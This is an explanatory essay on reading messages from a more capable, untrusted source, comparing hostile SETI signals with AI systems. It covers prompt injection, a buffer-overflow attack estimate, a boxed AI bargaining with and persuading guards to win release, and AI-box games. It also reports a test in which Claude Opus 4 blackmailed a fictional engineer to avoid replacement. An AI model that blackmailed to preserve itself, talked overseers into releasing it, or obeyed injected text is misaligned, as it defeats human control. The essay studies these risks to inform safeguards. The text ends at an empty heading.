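# Safely Reading Messages from a More Capable and Untrusted Source

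## Why might reading a message be dangerous?

People often have to rely on someone who knows more than they do and whose intentions they cannot check. Two groups of researchers have studied an extreme form of this problem. Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), who listen for artificial signals from space, have asked how to handle a message from an alien civilisation. Computer scientists and philosophers have asked how to use answers from an AI system that is more capable than its users and may not share their aims. In both cases, the message could be very valuable, but the recipients cannot judge all of it, and the sender may want to mislead or harm them.

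Suppose a sender offers a cure for a common cancer in a message of about a billion bits, enough plain text to fill some two hundred thick books. The message contains a compressed file of measurements, a recipe for a molecule, a program that calculates doses, and a long letter in which the sender explains how the disease works and urges the recipients to hurry. Scientists check the chemistry in the opening pages and find it correct. This is only weak evidence that the sender is friendly, because a hostile sender would also have made sure the opening pages were correct.

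The source is the alien civilisation or AI system that composed the message. The reader is all the people and machines that receive, decode, interpret or act on the message, including the computer attached to the telescope and the health minister who decides whether to make the drug. The payload is the part of the message that does the harm. It may be code, a design, an argument or a fact.

The payload is hard to find partly because a message can be very long. The physicist Richard Carrigan estimated that everything a person learns up to the end of graduate school would fit into 1 to 10 gigabytes, which a transmitter could send between stars using few resources. *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (Centauri Dreams, 2006) recounts his warning that a message can easily be so large that its underlying intent is not apparent.

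### Origins in fiction

The worry began in fiction. In 1961 the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot. Cooper (2026) notes in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* that the first radio search for alien signals had started only the year before. In the serial, scientists receive instructions for building a computer, and the finished computer gives them instructions for making a living creature. The British government continues the project because it yields missile designs and an enzyme that heals injured cells. Later the computer corrupts the enzyme's formula, and the biologist working with the enzyme falls ill.

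In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists on a Pentagon project make a strange substance from part of a signal and suspect for a while that it could serve as a weapon. They finish without knowing whether the senders were good or evil, or whether there was a message at all. The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) describes a scenario in which the signal contains an artificial mind. In the summary given in Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, people download a program from space that promises its new owners great opportunities. Once it has fooled them, it copies itself, destroys them and uses their planet to transmit further copies. According to Edge's *Interstellar Viruses*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had remarked in 1970 that instead of sending a picture of a cat, one could "send the cat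 itself".

Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) gives the opposing view. Its characters consider whether a machine described in an alien signal might be a trap, and decide that aliens would have simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. Among SETI researchers, Carrigan raised the possibility of harmful signals in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004).

### Four routes of harm

A payload can do its work by four routes, which differ in what the reader has to do before any harm occurs.

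The message may take over the machine that decodes it. In the cancer message, the compressed file would contain the payload. When a computer opened the file, the data would trigger a flaw in the software, and the sender's instructions would run without anyone having decided to run them. Studying the message on paper would avoid this, but Hippke and Learned (2018) point out in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can carry out billions of decompression steps by hand. A text document can also be a program. For example, TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is a full programming language, so a TeX document is code.

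Critics reply that a virus exploits particular flaws in particular software, which is why a Windows virus usually can't infect a Mac, and that distant aliens could not know what software humans use. For example, a message that arrives in 2026 from a planet 40 light-years away was sent in 1986. At that time, its senders could see Earth only as it was in 1946, when electronic computers had barely appeared. One commenter at Centauri Dreams concluded that if a signal did work as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it had not come from space. Turchin, who takes the wider danger very seriously, also finds direct infection implausible.

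None of this protects the reader of an AI system's answers, because such a system has learned from manuals and source code for the software its readers use. If a language model processes the message for the reader, the payload can be an ordinary sentence. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system takes the text as an instruction. For example, the cancer letter could contain a line telling any AI summariser to describe the molecule as safe.

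People may also choose to run the program or build the device. The payload is then in the recipe or the dose calculator, and compatibility is no longer a problem because the reader does the translating. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) shows that this would take little teaching. A list of sums such as 1 ? 1 = 2, 1 ? 2 = 3 and 2 ? 2 = 4 is enough to show that the unknown symbol means addition. Similar puzzles can define comparison, branching, memory and reusable functions. The reader can use these to write an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs step by step, and then run alien software of any complexity. The reader doesn't need to understand what the software is for, just as people look at compressed photographs without knowing how the compression works.

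The sender must also make the reader want to run the program. Turchin expects an attacking message to include a beacon to attract attention, a language lesson, plans for a simple computer, a program, and a bait. The bait might be help with medicine and energy, power over rival recipients, protection from a third civilisation, or access to a galactic network. Turchin thinks most people would see the danger, but that if the signal is public, somebody will always be willing to take the risk. Edge likewise predicts that laboratories all over the planet would copy such a program, try to decode it, and eventually compile it, on purpose or by accident. A cure is unusually good bait because people die if it is refused. Hippke and Learned ask what people should do if the cure consists of plans for nanobots, microscopic machines that would have to be released into the world, and nobody understands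 how they work. Programmers routinely take a milder version of this risk when they run AI-written code without reading every line.

Words alone may make people act against their own interests. The letter might persuade a government that a rival state is about to misuse the cure, or persuade a laboratory to skip a trial because patients are dying. If the source can hold a conversation, the appeal can become personal. Hippke and Learned imagine an alien AI, confined to one isolated computer, that offers a cure for cancer and asks for a 10% increase in computing capacity in return. The trade looks reasonable, but once people have agreed to it, they have no obvious point at which to stop trading. Then one night the AI tells a guard that it can save the guard's dying daughter in return for something small. Hippke and Learned also give the example of a short, crude message, "We will make your sun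 go supernova tomorrow", which could spread panic whether or not it was true. Experimenters have begun to measure how strongly written arguments influence people.

Finally, the message may be true and the knowledge in it dangerous. An accurate account of how a tumour escapes the immune system could cure patients but also help a hostile laboratory design a worse disease. Even a well-meaning civilisation might send such an account if it knew nothing of human politics. Sometimes rivalry over the knowledge would do more harm than its content. Cooper thinks the greatest risk in SETI is that nations would hoard what they received or fight over it. Safeguards that only check whether a claim is correct would not prevent these harms.

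A clever source would combine the routes. Bait, for example, uses persuasion to get people to build something. In *A for Andromeda*, each useful product of the alien computer makes the next instruction harder to refuse. A safeguard that blocks only one route can therefore leave the message as dangerous as before.

### An alien signal and an AI system compared

The two settings share these routes but give the reader very different means of defence.

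| | Alien signal | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One way; even from the nearest star a reply takes about eight years | Interactive; a reply takes seconds or minutes |
| Age of the message | Years at the least, possibly millions of years | New, written in response to the question |
| What the source knows about the reader | Probably nothing about human computers or languages | A great deal, from human writing and software |
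| Repeated questions | None; the transmitter may only repeat the same message | The reader can ask many times, in different words, and compare the answers |
| Testing and alteration | The source is out of reach | The makers can test the system, study its workings and retrain it |
| Control over who receives it | Anyone with a suitable telescope may pick it up | The operator can decide who sees an answer |

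The main protection against an alien source is that it knows little about its readers. It could not target a particular operating system, and it would struggle to target a particular human weakness. Readers lose that protection with an AI system, but they gain control over the source. The system's makers can ask it the cancer question a thousand times, hide questions with known answers among the unknown ones, and change the system if they dislike what they find. However, every question tells the source something about the person asking. Good behaviour under test is also inconclusive, because a capable source that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended.

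The contrast holds only while the alien message stays inert. McConnell observes that a message made of programs could interact with its readers in real time, so the distance to the sender would no longer matter. Hippke and Learned describe a message that begins by offering a galactic library in the form of an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions. They compare it to what AI researchers call an oracle, an AI system allowed only to answer questions. Anyone who ran the library would move from the situation in the table's first column to a worse version of the one in the second. They could restart the program and repeat their questions, but they would have no record of how it came to be and no tested method of changing its aims.

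We can only guess how likely an alien source is to be hostile. Sagan believed that a civilisation old enough to spend large amounts of energy on signalling must be peaceful. Hippke and Learned answer that if there are many civilisations, some may be bad, and that a malicious message takes far fewer resources than a fleet of warships. Turchin argues that a message that turns its victims' planets into new transmitters multiplies, whereas an honest encyclopedia does not, so most messages in circulation could be harmful even if most civilisations are kind. His reasoning is sound, but it assumes that one payload can succeed against many unfamiliar species, and there is no confirmed signal to test it on. Detecting a signal does not by itself pose any of these four dangers. Current SETI receivers average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which would blur out most content, and the danger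 starts only when somebody recovers the message and begins to work on it. Cooper quotes Michael Garrett, the director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, who calls the concern legitimate, though Cooper considers the risk small. Hippke and Learned consider it very small and urge people to read any message that arrives.

Cooper reports that in tests by the company Anthropic, its AI model Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. A staged test cannot show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, but it is enough to show that we cannot assume an AI system is friendly just because people built it.

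### The safeguards

Researchers in the two fields have proposed eight main kinds of protection, some of which appear in both literatures under different names.

- Quarantine keeps the message, and whatever machine processes it, cut off from other machines and people.
- Decontamination alters the message so that the payload no longer works while the useful content survives.
- Paraphrasing has a trusted party restate the message in its own words before anyone else reads it.
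- A limited-bandwidth channel lets the source send only a few bits, or a choice from a short fixed list, such as which of twelve known drugs to try first.
- A trusted monitor is a weaker system, believed not to work against the reader, that screens what the stronger one produces.
- Checkable claims come with a certificate, extra material that lets a weaker party verify the claim mechanically, without trusting whoever sent it.
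- Removing the motive to mislead means arranging matters so that the source gains nothing from a false or harmful answer.
- Restricting who reads confines the message to a small group, so that a payload which works on one person does not reach everyone.

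## What did SETI researchers propose for cleaning and isolating a message?

SETI researchers borrowed the ideas of quarantine and decontamination from biology. When astronauts brought the first Moon rocks to Earth in 1969, scientists isolated the rocks in case they carried microbes. The SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005) reports that Richard Carrigan, who worked at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, thought signals from space deserved similar treatment. In 1970, he and Nancy Carrigan had published *The Siren Stars*, a serial about the danger of such signals, in a science-fiction magazine.

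### Carrigan's proposals

Some researchers held that a signal could not harm a computer on Earth because the logic and code of human computers are too peculiar for an outsider to exploit. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan described this as a belief in an "impenetrable firewall" and suggested ways to probe it. In an interview for Space.com's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* (2003), he said that senders would almost certainly compress a long message, so they would have to include the procedure for decompressing it and would want the first layer of that procedure to be completely clear. This leaves a gap in the firewall, because a reader who follows the procedure is carrying out the sender's instructions.

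Carrigan called the cleaning step "denaturing". Cooking an egg denatures its proteins, which keep their atoms but lose the shape they need to function. Similarly, a denatured signal would presumably keep its information but lose its ability to act.

Carrigan's practical suggestions in 2003 were mostly about preparation. He wanted a workshop on messages and their impact, with experts on computers, languages and signalling from outside SETI. He wanted it held before the Allen Telescope Array, a new instrument that could search around the clock, began serious work. He also wanted a handling protocol like the one for samples from Mars, and precautions matched to the size of the message. He thought a beacon that repeats less than 100 kilobytes every ten seconds or so would need few precautions. The size rule makes sense as a defence against hidden intent, since 100 kilobytes of plain text is about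 the length of a novella and several people could read all of it. The imaginary cancer message, at a billion bits, is about 1,250 times longer.

Carrigan joked, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, that SETI might have to copy Odysseus, who sailed past the Sirens, by giving the programmers wax earplugs and tying the chief astronomer to the telescope to listen. In Homer's story, the sailors rowing the ship can't hear the song, and Odysseus, who hears it, can't move. A SETI project could sensibly divide the work the same way, so that whoever reads the message has no power to act on it and whoever runs the computers and laboratories has not read it. The arrangement fails once the reader passes on the contents, but reading the message has little point if nobody may pass them on.

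The comparison with microbes has its limits too. A microbe grows whether or not anyone understands it, so biologists can expose test animals to a sample and watch what happens. But a persuasive letter has no effect until somebody reads it, and a program can wait for a particular date or question before doing harm. If scientists sealed a message in an isolated computer for a month and nothing happened, they would have learned very little about whether it was safe.

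### Signal averaging

Carrigan's immediate worry was SETI@home, a project that since 1999 had sent radio telescope recordings to volunteers' home computers to search for signals. SC Media's *ET could hack internet* describes his fear that this could leave the volunteers' machines open to attack. The project would distribute anything harmful that a recording contained. According to a newspaper report that Information Security News reposted in 2005, Carrigan wanted SETI scientists to build safety features into their network to trap a damaging signal before it reached the internet.

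Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, replied that radio searches already had such a safety feature by accident, because their receivers average the incoming signal. If a transmitter sends 100,000 bits a second, a receiver that averages over one second turns them into a single number, the mean strength of the signal. This destroys any program the signal contained, and Shostak compared it to a microbe filter.

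He made an exception for optical searches, which look for laser flashes and could fairly easily record a long series of ones and zeros. SETI@home was another exception. *SETI@home* (2025), the project's own account, explains that it sent time-domain data, a moment-by-moment record of the radio signal, to more than 100,000 home computers. Such data can in principle preserve a message that averaging would destroy, so Shostak's reply does not cover the project that had worried Carrigan. However, the home computers only did arithmetic on the recordings to look for tones that stood out from the noise. They did not treat the data as instructions, so a sender would have had to exploit a mistake in the search software to take one over.

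Averaging would also give no protection after a discovery. People would then want the part of the signal that averaging removes, and astronomers would switch to instruments that could recover it.

### Leech's calculation

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Carrigan's scenario the "most bizarre movie-plot threat to date" in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (2005). *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* includes Marcus Leech's estimate of how hard the attack would be. Leech, a Canadian specialist, had directed the security area of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

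According to Turchin, programmers had already told Carrigan that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, so incoming data can't simply start to run. A common mistake called a buffer overflow can defeat this separation. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, the buffer, for incoming data. If the programmer forgot to check the data's length, a long input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it. That memory can include the return address, which is the location where the computer continues when the current routine ends. An attacker who replaces it with the location of the incoming data makes the computer run the data as a program.

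Leech asked whether an alien civilisation could do this blind, and he gave it every advantage he could think of. He assumed that the senders know about buffer overflows and know that humans use binary computers, eight-bit bytes and 32-bit addresses. He also assumed that the astronomers have vulnerable software and record every bit, and that the signal delivers about 10 kilobytes a second, the rate in Carrigan's scenario.

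The senders must first guess how the search program arranges its memory, because this determines how far the return address lies from the buffer. Leech allowed 10<sup>8</sup> possible layouts. They must then guess the number to put there. He allowed about 64 places where this part of memory might begin, each uncertain by some ten million addresses, and rounded the product up to 10<sup>9</sup>. Both guesses have to be right in the same attempt, so there are 10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> combinations. The shortest attempt is 256 bytes and takes about a fortieth of a second to send. If the astronomers kept the same software throughout, trying every combination would take roughly 80 million years, and on average the senders would succeed after half that time. With the longest attempts Leech considered, 4,096 bytes, the full search would take more than a billion years.

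A correct guess only makes the computer start running the senders' data, which must also be a working program for a processor the senders have never seen. Leech allowed 400 bytes for code that destroys the computer's contents and another 400 for code that spreads to other machines. He put the number of possible 800-byte strings at about 10<sup>2000</sup>, but a byte has 256 possible values, so the correct number is 256<sup>800</sup>, or about 10<sup>1927</sup>. He guessed that 10<sup>9</sup> of these strings would work, which is about one in 10<sup>1918</sup> using the corrected number. An attempt must also get the layout and the address right, so it succeeds about once in 10<sup>1935</sup> tries. Leech's own figure was one in 10<sup>2008</sup>, but the difference has no practical importance.

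His guess of 10<sup>9</sup> working programs is a weaker point, since it is almost certainly far too low. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, was only 376 bytes long. Code of that length would still work if 424 bytes of junk followed it, and there are more than 10<sup>1000</sup> ways to choose the junk. But the attacker still has to find the 376 bytes that matter, and there are about 10<sup>905</sup> strings of that length. The attack remains hopeless. (The worm also exposes a weakness in Carrigan's size rule. More than 250 copies of it would fit into a message that he thought needed few precautions.)

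Even a successful program would have to spread, and Leech doubted that any sender could guess how computers on Earth communicate. Most computers now use one family of protocols, but he listed about a dozen alternatives that were widely used until fairly recently.

All of this depends on the sender getting no feedback. Attackers on Earth can sometimes break into a program without seeing its code, but Leech points out that they need to observe how it responds. Similarly, a thief can solve a combination lock one wheel at a time if it clicks whenever a wheel is in the right position, but must otherwise try every combination. If Leech's aliens could learn that they had found the right layout before they started on the addresses, they would need at most 10<sup>8</sup> + 10<sup>9</sup> attempts instead of 10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>, and could send them all in less than a year.

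Leech noticed that his conclusion was odd, because security experts normally despise "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Attackers usually find out. But he thought an alien attack was one of the few threats that obscurity could adequately counter.

An AI system that has learned from human code does not have to search through 10<sup>1927</sup> strings for a working program, because it can write one. It may also get feedback, for example when a user pastes in an error message and asks for a correction. Leech's calculation therefore offers strong reassurance about a distant stranger but none about such an AI system. His other remark about security, that nobody can attack a properly constructed program through its inputs, applies in both cases.

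### Turchin's attack scenario

Turchin's sender describes a computer for the reader to build, whereas Leech's sender has to guess what computer the reader already owns. Turchin explains how each part of the attack, from the beacon to the bait, could work against readers whose software the sender has never seen.

The beacon could be any object that is visible from far away and plainly artificial, such as a star surrounded by structures that collect its light. Astronomers who study it find a much weaker radio signal nearby. The signal carries perhaps 100 bits a second, so a billion-bit message takes just under four months. The message then repeats, which lets the astronomers fill gaps and remove noise.

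The lesson begins with pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with a recurring mark at the end of each line. Turchin reasons that any civilisation able to receive the signal must have built a radio, so sender and reader both know transistors, capacitors and resistors. Showing a picture of each component beside a symbol teaches the reader a notation for circuits, which the sender can then use to transmit a diagram of a simple computer. This computer can be as simple as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a minimal computer, which by Turchin's count needs only six commands and a few tens of transistors or logic elements. In principle, it can carry out any computation. The reader doesn't have to build it from parts, because an ordinary computer can simulate it at trillions of operations a second.

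The program that follows is written for the machine in the diagram, so the sender doesn't have to break in or deal with the layouts, addresses and processor instructions that defeated Leech's sender. The sender only has to make somebody want to run the program, which is the purpose of the bait. Turchin thinks that if tens of thousands of people had the message, somebody would run it out of curiosity even without bait.

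The language lesson is probably harder than Turchin allows. Turchin has no doubt that people would recognise the pictures. The project *A Sign in Space* transmitted a simulated alien message for the public to decode, and thousands of people took part. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) reports that they extracted the signal within days but needed another year to decode the image inside it, a diagram of amino acids, even though humans had designed the message for other humans. However, a sender who wanted to be understood could make the lesson longer and more repetitive than an artistic project would, and a delay of some years would not matter much to the sender if the message had already travelled for centuries.

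Turchin proposed additions to the rules that SETI researchers follow after a detection. Under these additions, no one should follow instructions from a message, run a program from it, or build a mechanism it describes, and researchers should not store its contents on an internet-connected computer. Turchin also wanted to restrict who learns of the signal. He thought the best protection would be to postpone deliberate searches until humanity has a powerful AI of its own, which could check messages as antivirus software checks files. He concedes that a postponement is unlikely, and that an alien system with millions of years of development behind it might overcome humanity's AI. The plan would also have people rely on the advice of their own AI, which is another source more capable than they are.

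### Messages made of programs

The engineer Brian McConnell has argued that honest senders have excellent reasons to include programs in their messages, so a ban on running programs would affect honest messages as well as hostile ones. His *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2004) describes a message that defines an imaginary computer with a small set of numbered commands. After the arithmetic lessons, the reader has a table in which, say, 12 means add, 13 means subtract, 16 means store a number and 17 means recall it. The sender then builds larger functions from these commands, and programs from the functions.

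In his later essay, McConnell concluded that it would be surprising if no part of a message were a program. An interstellar link is slow and unreliable, and a reader who asks for a damaged passage again must wait years for it. The sender therefore has to add extra information that lets the reader repair errors, and compress the rest to save time. McConnell's example was the *Blue Marble* photograph of Earth, which takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed but only about 0.4 megabytes when heavily compressed, with some loss of detail. Data compressed this way looks like random numbers, and a reader who doesn't know the method has almost no hope of guessing it. The simplest remedy is to send the decoding program along with the data.

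Programs also explain some things better than pictures do. He estimates that a simulation of the thousand most important objects in the sender's planetary system would need less than 100 kilobytes. More elaborate programs could answer questions immediately on the sender's behalf. Garrett compares such a program to an alien version of today's large language models. It could be very valuable, but nobody could predict its behaviour.

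A professional programmer who read McConnell's essay doubted that any of this would work, having often struggled to maintain code that colleagues had written only recently. But people can run a program without understanding it. An alien program that nobody could run would do no harm as a program, and if people could both run and understand it, they could decide sensibly whether to continue. The danger comes from a program that is easy to run but hard to understand, and McConnell's method of teaching would produce such programs whatever the sender intended. He advises caution about where to run a general alien intelligence.

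Another of his readers suggested, as a compromise, that if the sender mixes plain and compressed passages, people could read only the plain ones. This would protect against attacks on the computer, but it would also throw away most of the content if the sender had followed McConnell's advice. For the cancer message, it would mean keeping the letter and discarding the measurements the scientists need to check it.

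The form of a message, including whether it contains programs, is weak evidence of the sender's intentions. A commenter at Centauri Dreams argued that kind senders would foresee how frightening a complex message is and would keep theirs simple. Hippke and Learned give humanity the same advice for its own transmissions, recommending plain text, images and music in simple formats, and no code. But an honest sender who cared more about efficiency might follow McConnell and include programs, and a hostile one could begin with simple text to gain trust.

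### The sealed computer on the Moon

Hippke and Learned divide messages according to whether a person can study them without running anything. Their example of a safe format is the SETI Decrypt Challenge, a practice message that the astronomer René Heller published in 2017. Its length, 1,902,341 bits, is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which suggests that the bits form seven pictures, each 359 dots by 757. People can then print the pictures and study them on paper, so any harm would have to come from their meaning. This would work even for a long message, since a billion bits in the same format would fill about 3,700 sheets.

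Reading a message on paper is impractical when it requires long calculations, such as decompression. A person who carried out one step a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years for a billion steps, so in practice a computer must do the work. Hippke and Learned conclude that the computer would then be running potentially harmful alien code. A document in TeX, the typesetting language, poses the same problem.

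This step in the argument is weaker than it looks. A decompression procedure is usually short, and if the sender has made it as clear as Carrigan expected, a programmer can understand it and write a new version. The computer then runs human code on alien data, as in Leech's calculation, and a distant sender has almost no chance of exploiting that code, though an AI system might have a good chance. Hippke and Learned's argument applies fully only when the program is too large to understand or is itself what the recipient wants, as with a dose calculator, a simulation or an artificial mind.

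They therefore turn to a message that offers a galactic library in the form of an AI. To make the case as safe as possible, they assume that only a small group inside a government has the message and keeps it secret. The group builds a computer in a box on the Moon to run the AI, and installs fusion bombs that the group can detonate remotely at any time.

Running the AI brings no benefit unless people can talk to it, so the quarantine deliberately includes a text channel, which the AI can use to bargain. It can offer cures in exchange for computing power, or work on a guard whose daughter is dying. Hippke and Learned also describe pressures that could free the AI without a technical fault in the box or a weakness in one guard. The AI may report that small errors in the construction of its box cause it terrible pain, and ask whether it is ethical to keep it there. Staff will have their own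 feelings about this, and one of them may tell the press. A movement might then form to free the AI, for religious or philosophical reasons or because it has promised to cure the sick. Dictatorships eventually fall, and a democratic government might be unable to resist a majority that wanted the AI released.

Hippke and Learned base their claim that the AI would win such conversations on earlier work about confined AI systems, which included informal role-played experiments. Garrett's doubt is more technical. He told Cooper that people might be able to study a download on a machine with no external connections, but that nobody could know what a program from a very advanced civilisation could do, and that there would probably always be some risk of a connection.

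### Is release certain?

Hippke and Learned then argue that if the AI has a nonzero chance of escaping in any single period, it will eventually escape. This is true only under a further, unstated assumption.

Let *p*<sub>n</sub> be the chance that the AI gets out in year *n* if it is still confined when the year begins. Its chance of staying confined for *N* years is the product (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>N</sub>). If the yearly chance of release is constant, this product shrinks towards zero, so release is certain in the long run. If the yearly chance falls, the outcome depends on how fast. As long as no single year makes release certain, the AI has some chance of staying confined for ever if the sum *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … is finite, and no chance if the sum grows without limit.

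The table compares four cases that all start with a 1% chance in the first year.

| Yearly chance of release | Released within 100 years | Released ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Certain |
| 1% at first, then half the previous year's chance | About 2% | About 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | About 5% | Certain, but it takes some 10<sup>30</sup> years to reach even odds |
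| 1% every year, and the experiment ends after five years | 5% | 5% |

In the third case, Hippke and Learned would be right given unlimited time, but not on any timescale that matters to people. In the second and fourth cases, they would be wrong. A non-zero chance of release in every period is therefore not enough to make release certain.

Their story does give reasons to expect the yearly chance to rise. The AI learns more about its guards with every conversation, each trade leaves it with more resources, and public sympathy may grow. To lower the chance, the group would have to take steps such as closing each weakness it discovered and regularly wiping the AI's memory. Ending the experiment is simpler, and the fusion bombs on the Moon are there for that purpose, but the group has to go through with it. At the end of the fifth year, the AI will have cured one disease and will be offering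 to cure another, and many people will want a sixth year. A fixed end date protects the reader only if the people who want to extend the experiment have no power to do so.

Ending one experiment also achieves little if others are running. Hippke and Learned assumed a secret message controlled by a single group, and they say containment is impossible if the signal repeats and amateurs can receive it. If a hundred laboratories each run the program, each with an independent 1% chance per year of letting it out, the chance that at least one does so within the first year is 63%, the same as for the single box after a century. If more laboratories keep joining, the sum in the formula keeps growing even if each one sticks to a strict end date. Garrett thinks that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of obtaining them, will be widely available before anyone understands that they have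 content. Quarantine would then depend on everyone with a copy, and guarding one computer well would not lower the risk from the others.

An AI company is in a better position as long as no one else has the system. It can save a copy, ask one question, and restore the copy, so that the system carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, although the user still remembers them all.

Garrett considers Hippke and Learned's paper the strongest version of the argument that messages carry technical hazards, but he takes what he calls a more measured position. He argues that people have reason to be careful even without assuming that aliens are hostile, because they may misread a harmless message, act on a wrong decoding, or run instructions they do not understand. He wants the contents handled prudently but sees no reason to presume that a message should go unread.

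Although the title of Hippke and Learned's paper calls decontamination impossible, their argument supports only the claim that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty. They still urge people to read messages, because they expect the possible benefit to outweigh a very small risk. They would have the reader destroy a complex message only if the reader were unwilling to accept any risk.

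## How far can words alone move a reader?

Hippke and Learned's story of the guard assumes that a clever enough source can talk a person into releasing it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested a version of this assumption in 2002. People had told him that a superhuman AI would be safe in sealed hardware with one text channel to its programmers, because the programmers could always refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI while a doubter played the gatekeeper, the one person able to release it.

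### The AI-box games

The two players typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not releasing him, but both gatekeepers released him.

He then wrote rules for future games, and some of them make the AI's task harder than it would be in reality. The player in the AI's role can't offer the gatekeeper real money, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI go. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a molecular factory doesn't count, although accepting a design is what could go wrong with the cancer message. Other rules take away the gatekeeper's defences. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that it has supplied one and decide how any test turns out. The gatekeeper may not consult friends, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to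 think, the players skip ahead a week.

Both players must keep everything except the outcome secret. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading the winning argument and deciding it would never have worked on them. But without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether the argument would persuade a real guard or only someone playing the game. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

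The later record is less impressive. Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. The gatekeeper who lost to him wrote afterward that they had not cared about the money, and doubted that he could beat anyone who did. Another player, Tuxedage, won a game and then lost the next two to opponents who had paid to play. One of those losses took two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. So a person may abandon a firm resolution after an evening's chat when little depends on it, but we can't estimate how often from a handful of games, or infer from a human player what a more capable system would achieve.

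### Moving opinions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of ten points means that people who would otherwise have averaged 50 averaged 60, not that one person in ten changed sides.

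GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points in conversation, and by 6.9 points when participants only read a 200-word message it had written. A letter from space is like the short message, because the reader can't get replies to objections, but on these figures a fixed text still has about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques that psychologists favour, such as reframing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than the bare instruction. Details about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for holding a view, added less than half a point. This is mildly reassuring about a source that studies its readers, but such a source might know far more personal things, such as that a reader's daughter is dying.

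The researchers also trained models to persuade. At each turn, a second model scored at least a dozen possible replies and picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it, while the researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add 1.6. They also estimated that combining the most effective methods they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. A source's persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on whether somebody has trained it to persuade, and is hard to predict from its general ability.

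### Competing with experts

These figures do not show whether a skilled human could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or a machine. In three of the experiments, the conversations were about ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

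| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically some 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better in major international contests; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
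| 43 of the same debaters, coached | A further eight hours or so with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI models | An instruction to persuade by supplying information | About 12.9 points |

To motivate the humans, the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and gave £1,000 to the best persuader in each expert group. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for. After allowing for chance, the researchers found that none of the 275 people they assessed individually did better than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human from one of the groups.

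The coaching tool let the debaters read the instructions of the AI that had beaten them and chat with it. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

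The researchers then limited the AI's speed and message length. Before coaching, a debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. They made the AI wait about as long as a debater and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages averaged roughly the debaters' length. In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restricted AI tied with them, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

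The number of factual claims probably explains much of this. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The researchers can't say why claims have this effect. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that convinces a particular person, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

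An operator could use this result by making an AI system write briefly and slowly. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it does not show which of them matters. These limits also leave the system about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so they protect readers much less than allowing it only a few bits would. Readers of an alien letter already set their own pace, but a billion bits could contain far more claims than they could check.

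### False claims and manipulative language

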